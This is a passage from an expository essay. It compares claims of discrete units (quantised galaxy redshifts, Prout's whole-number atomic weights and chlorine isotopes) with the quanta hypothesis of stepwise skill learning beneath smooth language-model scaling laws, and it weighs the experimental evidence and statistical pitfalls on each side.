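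Godłowski, Bajan and Flin, in *Weak redshift discretisation in the Local Group of Galaxies?*, disclosed their analysis choices and found only weak evidence of discrete redshifts. They tried ten treatments of the Sun's motion on samples of 28 to 46 nearby galaxies. One peak, at 24 km/s, reached the 95% level. Ten independent attempts would produce at least one such result by chance 40% of the time, but theirs overlapped, so the probability is lower.

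### Quasars in the 2dF surveys

The best-designed test concerned a related claim about quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. Some astronomers had reported that quasars seen close to a nearer galaxy tend to have redshifts at equal intervals of 0.09 in log(1 + z), where z is the redshift, so that each step multiplies 1 + z by about 1.23. Tifft's interval of 72 km/s corresponds to a change in z of only 0.00024, so refuting the quasar claim would not refute his.

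Napier supplied the prediction and the method but took no part in the analysis. Hawkins, Maddox and Merrifield (2002), in *No Periodicities in 2dF Redshift Survey Data*, followed his instructions using two large surveys from one Australian telescope. From 67,291 galaxies and 10,410 quasars, they selected 1,647 quasars close enough on the sky to a galaxy to be included in the test. They found no significant period at 0.09 or at any other value.

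Hawkins and colleagues also explained how the earlier signal could have arisen. Surveys miss quasars above and below certain redshifts, so the data cover a limited range. A range from 0 to 0.7 contains 7.8 steps of 0.09, so some positions within a step occur eight times and others only seven. This looks like a weak period even if the redshifts are random. They reduced the effect by giving less weight to quasars near the ends of the range, after checking on simulated data that a real period would still be detectable. In an older set of 116 quasars, the peak at 0.09 then shrank to about one standard error above the noise.

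Defenders of periodic redshifts continued to report them. *Periodicities of Quasar Redshifts in Large Area Surveys* (2005) counts quasars from the same survey by brightness and redshift, and finds the expected peaks among the brighter ones. It relies largely on the look of the plots and claims that sophisticated statistics are unnecessary. Visual inspection is a poor substitute for a null model when there are many bumps to choose from. *Quantized Redshift and its significance for recent observations* (2024) reports periods in both quasars and galaxies, but these periods vary with the data set and the range of redshifts.

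Hartnett and Hirano (2007), in *Galaxy redshift abundance periodicity from Fourier analysis of number counts N(z)*, report three spacings, the smallest of which is about 3,000 km/s, more than 40 times Tifft's. They interpret the spacings as shells of galaxies left by oscillations in the expansion of the universe, so the redshifts themselves would not have to come in multiples of a fixed unit. Galaxies do gather in walls around emptier regions, so a fair null model has to include that clustering.

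### Why only one unit lasted

Relative to the proposed unit, charge measurements were more precise than the early redshift measurements, but only about as precise as the best ones. A 1% error in a charge of ten electrons is 10% of the unit. Guthrie and Napier's error of 3 km/s was 8% of their proposed 37.5 km/s step. However, such precise redshifts existed for relatively few galaxies. The 2dF galaxy survey was enormous, but its typical error of about 85 km/s was too large to reveal a step of 37.5 or 72 km/s.

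Larger samples help only if the errors stay small. Bajan and colleagues examined 2,522 galaxies in the Hercules supercluster, including those with less accurate redshifts, and found peaks at 73 and 24 km/s with only 95% confidence. If every galaxy followed a 73 km/s period, the quantogram should reach a height of about 7 with a typical error of 25 km/s, but less than 1 with an error of 35 km/s. The weak result therefore counts against a strong period only if the errors were closer to 25 km/s. Bajan and colleagues concluded that the effect was "not well established", but left open that it might exist.

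The quasar result is easier to interpret. The new sample was almost eight times larger than the one behind the previous claim, so a real period should have produced about eight times the power in the same analysis. The analysis found no significant peak. Millikan could test his unit of charge again with each new drop, and each time the charge changed on a drop already in view. The nearest equivalent in AI is to score one model repeatedly during training on a fixed set of items.

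The two cases also differed in how independent the agreeing measurements were. Two radio telescopes that observe the same galaxies should get the same redshifts, and so the same chance pattern if those galaxies happen to have one. The measurements of electric charge from oil drops, radioactive particles and X-rays used different samples, and a mistake about the viscosity of air affects only the oil-drop measurement.

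## Discrete skills beneath a smooth average loss

A language model's loss is an average, usually over millions of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics starts from the observation that this loss falls smoothly as models grow. But if a network learned thousands of skills, each suddenly and at a different time, its average loss would still fall smoothly, with almost no trace of the individual steps.

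### The quanta hypothesis

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that neural networks learn in this way. Its quanta hypothesis consists of three claims.

- Predicting text takes a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends on which ones it has learned.
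- Some quanta reduce the average loss more than others. Networks learn the most useful ones first, and larger networks get further down the list.
- The frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law, so a few quanta matter all the time and a great many matter rarely.

The name comes from Max Planck's quanta of energy. Quanta of skill can differ in how much they lower the loss, so the hypothesis does not predict evenly spaced scores.

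The smooth average follows from these claims and one simplification, which is that predicting any given token depends on a single quantum. Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The share of tokens that depend on quantum k is

p_k = k^−(a+1) / Z

where a is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to one. A token has a high loss until the network learns its quantum and a low loss afterwards. Call the difference Δ. Once a network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss exceeds the lowest possible value by

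excess loss = Δ × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (Δ / aZ) × n^−a

The last step replaces the sum with the area under the curve x^−(a+1) from n onwards, which is n^−a / a. The table shows the result for a = 1 and Δ = 1.

| Quanta learned | Excess loss | Reduction from learning one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

In every row, learning one more quantum cuts the loss on the tokens that depend on it from 1 to 0. The average loss falls by less in each successive row because fewer tokens depend on the quantum being learned.

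Michaud and colleagues then relate n to model size and data. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−a. If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, n grows with the amount of data D as D^(1/(a+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 1, learning ten times as many quanta takes a hundred times as much data. The exponent for data should therefore always be smaller than the one for model size.

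The hypothesis could also explain why scores on some BIG-bench tasks jump while others climb gradually. A task's score jumps if the task depends on one quantum, or on several that networks learn at about the same size, and climbs gradually if the quanta it needs are far apart on the list.

However, gradual learning could also produce a smooth power law. If the loss on each token fell gradually over a tenfold range of model sizes, and rarer skills still came later, the average would follow a power law with the same exponent. The exponent comes from the frequencies of the skills, and making every drop gradual in the same way changes only the constant in front of n^−a. Evidence for steps therefore has to come from the curves for individual tasks or tokens.

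### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data built to match it. In a parity problem, a network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether certain unspecified positions contain an odd number of 1s. The team mixed 500 such problems, each with its own three positions among 100 bits, and added further bits to indicate which problem to solve. The problems' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4, so the most common problem appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

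The loss on each problem stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of the problems' frequency, and the average loss over all 500 problems fell smoothly. Networks also failed to learn individual problems below a rough threshold of model size or data.

Parity suits the hypothesis unusually well because a network that uses only two of the three positions can do no better than a coin flip, so partial progress doesn't reduce the loss. The experiment shows that sudden learning can produce a smooth average loss, but its data was designed to contain separate skills, which ordinary text may not contain.

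Even here, the theory predicted that the loss would fall with the number of training steps with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. Rare problems took less time to learn than expected, with learning time proportional to p^−0.81 instead of p^−1. Using the measured −0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the finite list of problems, since the loss falls faster than a power law when few are left to learn.

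### Single tokens in the Pythia models

For real text, Michaud and colleagues used seven Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. Across the first six models, the average loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083. They left the seventh out of the fit because it was off the curve. At that rate, halving the loss would take a model about 4,200 times larger.

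The loss dropped abruptly from one model size to the next on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. The token losses also lacked the bimodal distribution seen on the parity problems, where a network had either solved a problem or not. Although losses near zero were by far the most common, most of the average loss came from tokens to which the models gave a probability of between about 0.1% and 3%.

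Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual tokens by assuming that several quanta help to predict each one. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call such tokens polygenic and those that depend on a single quantum monogenic. If five quanta each lowered the loss on a token a little, its curve would have five small steps, which would look like a slope when measured at only seven sizes. This explanation is possible, but enough small steps could fit almost any falling curve. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat improvement as smooth.

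The sharp drops are also uncertain because each size had only one training run. Suppose the loss on a token were equally likely to be high or low at each of the seven sizes, independently of the others. Three highs followed by four lows would then occur in one token out of 128, or about 78,000 times in 10 million tokens. Real losses are much less random, but a search for the sharpest examples in such a large set will find some due to chance. Michaud and colleagues say that training several seeds at each size would be a better test.

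In a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud concedes that some sharp drops differ between seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Some of these drops may be noise, and others may be real steps whose timing depends on chance, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition networks. Telling them apart takes many runs.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they computed the gradient, which gives the change in the model's parameters that would reduce the loss fastest. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so the researchers grouped the tokens by gradient. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a numbered sequence.

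According to the theory, the sizes of the groups, ranked from largest to smallest, should fall off with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the parity problems, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. An error of this size matters a great deal because a is the small amount by which the exponent's magnitude exceeds 1. If a were 0.24 instead of 0.083, halving the loss would take a model 18 times larger instead of 4,200 times larger. The agreement is therefore too loose to support the theory much.

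### A plateau at half a bit

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, repeated the parity experiment with 64 problems of two positions each. The loss on each problem dropped sharply, at a different point in training. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the median drop on a single problem. This ratio depends on the experiment's design. The most common problem came up 64 times as often as the rarest, and a wider range of frequencies would have spread the drops further apart.

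The network usually learned common problems first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Two runs with new seeds gave −0.77 and −0.71. Two more, in which Minniti and colleagues reassigned the frequencies among the problems, gave −0.71 and −0.63. Frequency clearly affects the order of learning but doesn't fully determine it, contrary to the simplest version of the hypothesis.

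A second experiment tested tasks that need more than one skill. Each of 32 tasks combined two parities, one unique to that task and one shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only one parity can determine the answer half the time and must guess the other half, so its loss should level off at half a bit (0.35 in the natural-logarithm units used earlier).

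In the task that Minniti and colleagues single out, the network learned the first parity by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit for thousands of steps and fell sharply when the network learned the shared parity. Minniti and colleagues had calculated the plateau's height from the task alone, which makes this better evidence than a curve that only looks like a staircase. However, the result comes from one task in one run, and the plateau shows how much the network could predict but not how it made its predictions.

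Another result complicates the idea of a single list of quanta. Minniti and colleagues built pairs of problems in which one, the child, used the answer to the other, the parent. The networks learned the parent first in all 96 cases when the two were about equally common, but they learned the child first in 73 of the 96 when the child was five times as common. The building blocks a network uses may therefore depend on its training data as well as the task.

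### Thirteen candidates in a small Transformer

Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a network whose skills they had not specified. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to turn numerals such as 346 into English words, using 300 examples. They estimated how much the training updates at each stage reduced the loss on each word the network had to produce. They then searched each layer for groups of predictions that improved together, treating each prediction as either fully in a group or not in it at all. They stopped adding groups when the next one would have accounted for less than 3% of the original variation.

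The method gave 13 candidate quanta with a cut-off of 3% and 22 with a cut-off of 1%, so 13 is not a count of separate skills in the network. Some candidates loosely matched recognisable features of the task, such as whether a number has anything after its hundreds digit.

The recovered quanta are not independent evidence that skills are discrete, because the method allows only all-or-nothing membership. On new data, the all-or-nothing description accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in the three layers, while a description with the same number of components but no such restriction accounted for 75% to 79%. Part of the difference comes from a separate rule against negative values, so it is not clear how much comes from the all-or-nothing restriction alone.

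Minniti and colleagues also built a working model from the 13 candidates. It chose the right next word 86.3% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the original network. The gap was much wider on whole numbers scored by exact match, at 45.7% against 70.3%. The researchers say they have not yet tested the framework on natural language or large models, and that complex skills may develop gradually.

### When models learn each token

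The largest test on real text comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens throughout. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, which is flat, then falls, then is flat again, and called the middle of the fall the token's learning time.

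Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had late ones, roughly following a power law. Wang and colleagues replaced each token's curve with a copy of one average curve, placed at that token's learning time. Together, the copies closely reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. The results were similar in 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 runs with models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters.

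Part of this agreement is expected, because the learning times came from the same curves that make up the average. It is more informative that a single curve fit both early and late tokens. Tokens differed much more in when their loss fell than in how it fell.

It is harder to say whether the falls count as steps, because an S-shaped curve is itself smooth, and fitting one to a gradual decline will still produce a learning time. Wang and colleagues describe the curve as a simple way to extract the main change from noisy data, and do not claim that losses follow it exactly. In another experiment they used power laws to describe the loss on whole training samples, so averaging over the tokens in one sample was apparently enough to make a smooth formula useful.

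They also compared three runs with different seeds. In the examples they show, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time in each run. This seems to conflict with the differences Michaud reports for the 160-million-parameter model, but the two sets of examples come from different models, and neither is a random sample of tokens.

Wang and colleagues used the learning times to weight training samples, giving more weight to those with many tokens that a reference model had learned during a chosen period. The validation loss then fell 11% faster. The method works whether models learn tokens suddenly or gradually, as long as they learn them at predictable times.

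*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple and composite tasks through the training of models from four families. One composite task was to put a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and composite tasks usually came after their components. This agreement between models disappeared when the threshold was instead a fixed share of each model's own best score.

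A shared order fits the second claim of the quanta hypothesis, but it would also appear if every skill improved smoothly and some were harder than others. Liu and colleagues scored the tasks by exact match, so their data cannot show which explanation is right. They also criticise the hypothesis for treating quanta as independent when skills build on one another, and note that researchers can identify quanta only after training.

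### Exponents for size and data

The quanta formula predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the size exponent. The best-known published fit, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, modelled the loss as a constant plus one term for model size and another for data, with exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. From a size exponent of 0.34, the formula predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is fairly close. Researchers at Epoch AI later found a problem with the original fit and, from a reconstruction of the study's data, got 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. In the new fit the data exponent is larger, which the formula does not allow. Michaud's essay accepts that the predicted exponents do not match refitted laws.

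Minniti and colleagues give a more flexible version, in which rarer quanta may need more parameters or more examples. Two extra constants describe how fast these requirements grow as quanta become rarer. With a = 1, values of about 1.9 for parameters and 0.7 for examples would reproduce the exponents 0.35 and 0.37. Many other combinations would too, so matching the two exponents no longer tests the theory.

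They tested the simpler version, with equal costs, on parity problems whose frequencies they controlled. The exponents for model size came within 6% of the predictions. The exponents for data came within 27%, but this agreement depends on which part of training is fitted. In one case, the predicted exponent was 0.25 and the fitted one was 0.29, yet fitting the earlier and later halves of the same stretch of training separately gave 0.43 and 0.12.

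The hypothesis does better at describing how size and data interact. The Chinchilla formula implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. If both size and data limit the number of quanta a network can learn, a small model should benefit less, because it has no room for what the extra data could teach it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a formula of this kind based on Michaud's essay:

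loss = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+a)))^a

N is the model size, U is the number of different tokens in the training data, and E, A, B and a are constants to fit. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with multiple passes over 100 to 400 million tokens.

Larger models gained more from extra data, as the quanta formula predicts. The quanta formula has one fewer constant than the Chinchilla formula, yet its typical error was about half as large (0.013 compared with 0.027). Adding a constant for how abruptly the limiting factor changes from model size to data reduced the error to 0.008. Xu and colleagues also fitted each formula without the largest data sets, then used it to predict the results for those data sets. The errors were 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula, 0.015 for the quanta formula and 0.006 for the modified quanta formula.

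This is good evidence that the effects of size and data do not simply add up when data are scarce, but weaker evidence for quanta. Other theories in which the scarcer resource holds back learning make similar predictions, and Xu and colleagues mention one that leads to the same limiting behaviour. The formula also does not depend on whether networks learn each skill suddenly.

### A weaker claim and a smooth rival

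Michaud concedes that no clean experiment could refute the quanta hypothesis. A defender can explain a token whose loss falls gradually by assuming that it depends on more quanta, and a drop that comes at different times in different seeds by assuming some luck in the order of learning. If the scaling exponent is wrong, the defender can assume that some quanta take more resources to learn than others. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, and some may be true. But together they leave few results that would count against the hypothesis, much as Tifft's growing set of allowed periods could accommodate almost any redshift spacing.

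The essay also sets out a "weak" version of the hypothesis, in which larger models do better mainly because they have learned more things, many of them rarely useful. This version is the least affected by the difficulties above, and it leaves open whether models learn each thing suddenly. The token data from Wang and colleagues fit it well.

The main rival view is that networks approximate a single smooth function, more finely as they get larger, and learn nothing discrete. Michaud and colleagues cite work by Sharma and Kaplan that derives a power law from this idea. If the inputs vary in d independent ways, and a network with N parameters divides the input space into about N regions, each region is about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network fits a straight line or flat surface within each region, its error is proportional to the square of the width, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent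 of 0.083, as in the Pythia models, would correspond to d of about 48.

Both theories lead to power laws, so we can't use the average loss to choose between them. The rival view doesn't easily explain why some mechanisms form abruptly, such as induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. But predictions of many tokens improve a little at every model size, which is hard to explain with the quanta hypothesis. Both theories may be partly right, since networks may learn some things suddenly and refine others gradually.

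The two theories' predictions should differ most clearly in repeated training runs at closely spaced model sizes. If a token depends on one quantum, each run should have either a high or a low loss on it, and the share of low-loss runs should grow with model size. If networks only refine a smooth function, the losses at each size should cluster around a single value that falls gradually as size increases. For a token that depends on dozens of quanta, the two theories predict nearly the same thing, so the comparison is useful only for tokens whose loss drops sharply, which were a minority in the Pythia data.

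## Atomic weights and Prout's whole numbers

Nobody has yet found a clean way to separate the discrete skills that may lie behind a language model's average loss. Nineteenth-century chemists had a similar problem without knowing it. An element's atomic weight is the mass of its atoms relative to those of a standard element. Chemists measured it on samples containing vast numbers of atoms and assumed that the atoms were all alike. But some elements were mixtures of atoms with different masses, each close to a whole number, and the average of those masses could fall well between whole numbers.

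### Prout's table

The English physician William Prout published two papers on atomic weights anonymously in 1815 and 1816. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, which reprints both with notes, distinguishes two hypotheses in them: that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, and that hydrogen is the "first matter" from which all the other elements are made.

Prout relied mostly on other chemists' measurements, which he adjusted. His figure for oxygen shows how fragile the evidence was. Hydrogen is so light that chemists found it hard to weigh, so Prout calculated its density from that of ammonia. Two volumes of ammonia contain three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen, so if the density of air is 1,

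hydrogen = (2 × 0.5902 − 0.9722) / 3 = 0.0694

Here 0.5902 is the density of ammonia and 0.9722 is Prout's figure for nitrogen. His figure for oxygen, 1.1111, is 16 times the resulting density of hydrogen. But the formula subtracts one large number from another to get a small one, which magnifies any error. If the density of ammonia had been 1% higher, oxygen would have come out at about 15 times hydrogen, and if it had been 1% lower, at about 17 times.

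Giunta (2003), in *Prout's hypothesis*, lists the measured densities that Prout quoted and the adjusted ones that he used. Dividing each by the matching figure for hydrogen gives these ratios:

| Gas | Measured densities | Prout's adjusted densities |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Oxygen | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Chlorine | 34.0 | 36.0 |

Prout's value for the density of hydrogen was more accurate than the measured one. His adjustment to chlorine is harder to defend. He raised the measured density of hydrogen chloride by about half a percent because his figures for oxygen and nitrogen were also slightly above the measured ones. Without that change, his method would have given 35.8 for chlorine instead of 36.

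Prout's main table also lists atomic weights from other chemists' experiments. With hydrogen set to 1, the weights of the 12 elements other than hydrogen and oxygen are on average 0.20 from the nearest whole number. If atomic weights were no more likely to fall near whole numbers than anywhere else, the expected distance would be 0.25, and 12 elements would average 0.20 or less about one time in nine. The measurements therefore gave the rule little support, and most of the whole numbers in his table came from rounding. He rounded iron and zinc "from analogy", and noted that nearly all his numbers were divisible by 4. These included 24 for sodium, 36 for chlorine and 40 for potassium, whose modern values are 22.99, 35.45 and 39.10.

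The experiments were good for their time but could not have settled the question. As Le Moyne College points out, an error of 1% would allow potassium to be anywhere from 39 to 41 times as heavy as hydrogen. For an element 200 times as heavy, the same percentage error spans four units.

### Half units and quarter units

In 1825 the Scottish chemist Thomas Thomson published a book of experiments supporting the rule. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analyst of the period, replied that the kindest thing Thomson's contemporaries could do was to forget the book. Berzelius's own measurements showed no simple relation between atomic weights. According to Kragh's *Before Bohr* (2010), leading chemists from Berzelius to Mendeleev rejected Prout's hypothesis, but the idea that all matter has a common ingredient remained popular.

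Chlorine was the main difficulty, because better measurements kept giving a value close to 35.5. In the 1840s the Swiss chemist Charles Marignac suggested that the rule might hold if the unit were half hydrogen's weight. Jean-Baptiste Dumas later allowed the weights of some elements to be multiples of a quarter of hydrogen's.

Jean Stas, a Belgian chemist who had worked with Dumas, spent years testing these proposals. He wrote in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860) that he had begun with almost complete confidence in Prout's rule but came to call it a "pure illusion". He concluded that the weights of the elements have no common divisor.

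One of his measurements shows why. He measured how much potassium chloride reacts with 100 parts of silver, and his results ranged from 69.099 to 69.107. Atomic weights of 108 for silver, 39 for potassium and 35.5 for chlorine predict 68.981. His average differed from this by about 15 times the range of his results, even though the prediction already allowed chlorine a half unit rather than a whole number.

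On a scale where oxygen is 8, Stas's weights for seven elements were 14.04 for nitrogen, 16.037 for sulphur, 23.05 for sodium, 35.46 for chlorine, 39.13 for potassium, 103.453 for lead and 107.943 for silver. The table compares their average distance from the nearest multiple of each proposed unit with the distance expected by chance. The last row adds an even smaller unit.

| Unit | Average distance expected by chance | Average distance in Stas's data | Probability of a fit at least this close by chance |
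|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 9% |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.5% |
| 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.06 | about 30% |
| 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.04 | about 90% |

Moving from a half unit to a quarter barely reduced the distances, although chance alone would have halved them. The quarter unit therefore fits no better than chance. It also fails for potassium, whose weight is almost exactly midway between 39 and 39.25.

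The half unit looks much better, but chemists had chosen it to fit chlorine, so the 0.5% overstates the evidence, as it would for Thom's yard. With modern formulas, chlorine is the only one of the seven that needs a half unit. Stas's figure for lead, 103.5, is half the modern atomic weight of about 207, because chemists then disagreed about the formulas of lead compounds.

Every possible weight is within q/2 of a multiple of q, so measurements with an error as large as q/2 cannot contradict the claim that atomic weights are multiples of q. Two independent sets of Stas's experiments gave 107.943 and 107.924 for silver, a difference of 0.019. He therefore could not have tested a unit of 0.02, for which q/2 is 0.01. Defenders of a common ingredient argued that its particles might weigh a hundredth or even a thousandth as much as a hydrogen atom. This was possible, but no one could have tested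 it with the balances of the time.

Marignac accepted Stas's measurements but not his conclusion. Most of the weights were so close to Prout's numbers that he could not believe the match was an accident. He suggested that when particles of a common material combine into an atom, the atom might not weigh exactly as much as the particles did separately. Le Moyne College describes this as wild speculation for its time.

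### Strutt's odds

Robert Strutt, an English physicist, quantified Marignac's impression in *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers* (1901), putting the chance of a coincidence at no more than about 1 in 1,000.

Other figures from the period lead to much the same conclusion. Vincent (1902), in *On a general numerical connexion between the atomic weights*, lists the weights with hydrogen as 1. Chemists also used a scale on which oxygen is exactly 16, and the table converts the weights of eight common elements to that scale.

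| Element | Atomic weight (oxygen = 16) | Distance from nearest whole number |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Carbon | 11.99 | 0.01 |
| Nitrogen | 14.04 | 0.04 |
| Sodium | 23.05 | 0.05 |
| Sulphur | 32.07 | 0.07 |
| Chlorine | 35.45 | 0.45 |
| Potassium | 39.11 | 0.11 |
| Bromine | 79.95 | 0.05 |

The distances add up to 0.79, so the average is 0.10, compared with the 0.25 expected if the weights were spread evenly. The probability that eight random distances have a total of T or less is approximately

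(2T)⁸ / 8!

when T is well below 1. For T = 0.79 this is about 1 in 1,000. Adding silver and lead, which Stas had also measured carefully, lowers it to about 1 in 5,600.

The result depends on the scale. With hydrogen as 1, oxygen is 15.88 and bromine is 79.35. If oxygen replaces hydrogen in the list, the average distance from the nearest whole number is 0.16, and the probability of weights this close by chance rises to about 1 in 24. The strong evidence was therefore for a unit of one sixteenth of oxygen's weight, which is slightly less than Prout's proposed unit, the weight of hydrogen. Chemists used the oxygen scale for practical reasons, since they determined many atomic weights from compounds with oxygen, so Strutt's odds did not simply come from a search for the best unit.

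Other numerical rules of the period allowed much more choice. Vincent describes how the chemist Edmund Mills sorted the elements into 16 groups by trial and then picked a whole number for each element to make his formula fit. Vincent says close agreement is no surprise with so much choice. His own rule, that the nth atomic weight is (n + 2) to the power 1.21, needed 15 gaps in the list of elements to cover them all.

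The low probability made chance a poor explanation, but it did not show that the weights were exact multiples of anything, which Stas's results had already ruled out. Seven of the eight elements were within about a tenth of a whole number, while chlorine was almost as far away as possible. If the weights had only a rough tendency toward whole numbers, the distances should have varied more evenly.

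### Two kinds of chlorine

In *Isotopes and Atomic Weights*, the English physicist Francis Aston traces the difficulty to John Dalton's assumption, made at the start of the nineteenth century, that all atoms of an element have the same weight. Chemists and physicists treated this almost as an article of faith. According to Aston, the only hint that it might be wrong was the "mixture of order and disorder" among the atomic weights.

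William Crookes suggested in 1886 that an atomic weight might be an average over atoms with different whole-number weights, but he had no way to separate those atoms. A mixture of atoms weighing 35 and 37 can have any average between those numbers, depending on the proportions, so his suggestion could explain almost any atomic weight but did not predict what any of them would be.

Radioactivity provided a test. Uranium turns into lead through a series of steps, and in eight of them the atom loses a helium nucleus weighing 4 units. In *The Structure of the Atom*, Wilson (1916) subtracts these 32 units from uranium's atomic weight of 238.18 and gets 206.18 for the resulting lead. Ordinary lead had an atomic weight of 207.15. Theodore Richards measured lead from radioactive minerals, most of them uranium ores, and found values as low as 206.4. Frederick Soddy got 208 for lead from thorium minerals,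 which also matched the value predicted for it.

These kinds of lead are isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in mass but have nearly identical chemistry. Stas purified his materials with great care, but ordinary chemical purification does not separate isotopes, so more accurate weighing would only have given him a more accurate average of their masses.

Aston separated atoms by mass with an instrument now called a mass spectrograph. It sends a beam of charged atoms through electric and magnetic fields, which deflect each atom according to its mass and charge, so different masses form separate lines on a photographic plate. Aston (1919) reported in *The Constitution of the Elements* that chlorine produced lines at 35 and 37, and he did not mention a line at 35.5.

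Several other lines supported this reading. Atoms that had lost two electrons appeared at half their true masses, at 17.5 and 18.5. Hydrogen chloride gave lines at 36 and 38, and a fragment of phosgene with one atom each of carbon, oxygen and chlorine gave lines at 63 and 65. In each pair the lighter line was three or four times as strong as the heavier one. A ratio of 3 to 1 implies an average atomic weight of 35.5 and a ratio of 4 to 1 implies 35.4, which agrees with the weight chemists had measured for decades.

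Modern measurements put about 76% of chlorine atoms at a mass of 34.97 and 24% at 36.97, so the average is

0.76 × 34.97 + 0.24 × 36.97 = 35.45

Chlorine's apparent half unit was an accident of these proportions. If the mixture had been 60% and 40%, the average would have been about 35.8, and Marignac would have had no reason to suggest a half.

Most of the elements close to whole numbers consist almost entirely of one isotope. All natural sodium atoms have a mass of about 23, and more than 99% of nitrogen atoms have a mass of about 14. Potassium is about 93% potassium-39 and nearly 7% potassium-41, which raises its average to 39.10. Bromine is more awkward for Strutt's calculation because it is a nearly equal mixture of atoms with masses of about 79 and 81. Its average is close to 80, although natural bromine contains no atoms of that mass. Silver is similar, with isotopes at 107 and 109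 and an average close to 108. Averaging had the opposite effect on chlorine, where it hid the isotopes' whole-number masses.

### The missing mass

By December 1919 Aston had measured more than 40 masses of atoms and molecules, and all were whole numbers on the scale where oxygen is 16. This pattern became known as the whole-number rule. The measurements were not independent tests, because the mass of a molecule follows from those of its atoms. But they included both isotopes of chlorine, which had seemed to contradict Prout for most of a century.

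Aston had not yet measured hydrogen when he wrote this. He soon found its mass was about 1.008, so the one clear exception to the rule was the element Prout had chosen as the unit. In 1860, Stas had already thought that the accepted weight of hydrogen was probably wrong by about 1 part in 200, because his weights for nitrogen and for ammonium, which contains four more hydrogen atoms, differed by 4.02 instead of 4.

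The whole number for each isotope equals the number of protons and neutrons in its nucleus. The exception arises because these particles release energy when they bind, so by Einstein's relation E = mc² the nucleus has less mass than its separate parts. For example, four hydrogen atoms have a total mass of 4.031, while a helium atom has a mass of 4.003, or 0.7% less.

For most heavier atoms the reduction is between 0.7% and 0.9%. Because it varies so little between elements, setting oxygen at 16 corrects for nearly all of it, which is why atomic weights were closer to whole numbers on the oxygen scale than on the hydrogen scale. The small differences that remain mostly reflect how tightly each nucleus is bound. The lighter isotope of chlorine weighs 34.70 times as much as a hydrogen atom, so Prout's exact rule is false even for a pure isotope. Marignac's guess that an atom might weigh less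 or more than its ingredients was right.

### Atoms and test items

Chemists had good reason to drop Prout's rule, because it made an exact claim about atomic weights and precise measurements refuted it. But those measurements were averages over many atoms, so they could not show whether each atom contained a whole number of some unit. Finding that out required an instrument that separated atoms by mass.

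This history is little reason to believe in other rejected units. Someone could always defend a failed unit by supposing that the measured values are averages over a hidden mixture, just as chemists had defended Prout by making the unit smaller. The supposition deserves belief only when it leads to a testable prediction, as it did for lead from uranium and thorium.

A benchmark score, like an atomic weight, is an average over things that may differ. Plotting success on each item separately is a little like separating isotopes. If networks learn separate skills, it could reveal sudden gains that a smooth average would hide. However, all-or-nothing scoring allows only 0 or 1 for each answer, whatever the model is like, whereas nothing in Aston's instrument forced the masses to be whole numbers. A model's chance of solving an item can also change throughout training, while an atom of chlorine-35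 has the same mass in every sample.

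## Repeated training runs that split into two groups

An average over training runs can hide a split between two kinds of run. Zhao and colleagues found such a split in networks trained on addition, and similar ones in experiments on MMLU and on grammar.

### Adding 40-digit numbers

In the addition experiment, small Transformers were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the models wrote each answer starting with the units digit, and the problems included markers showing which digits belonged together.

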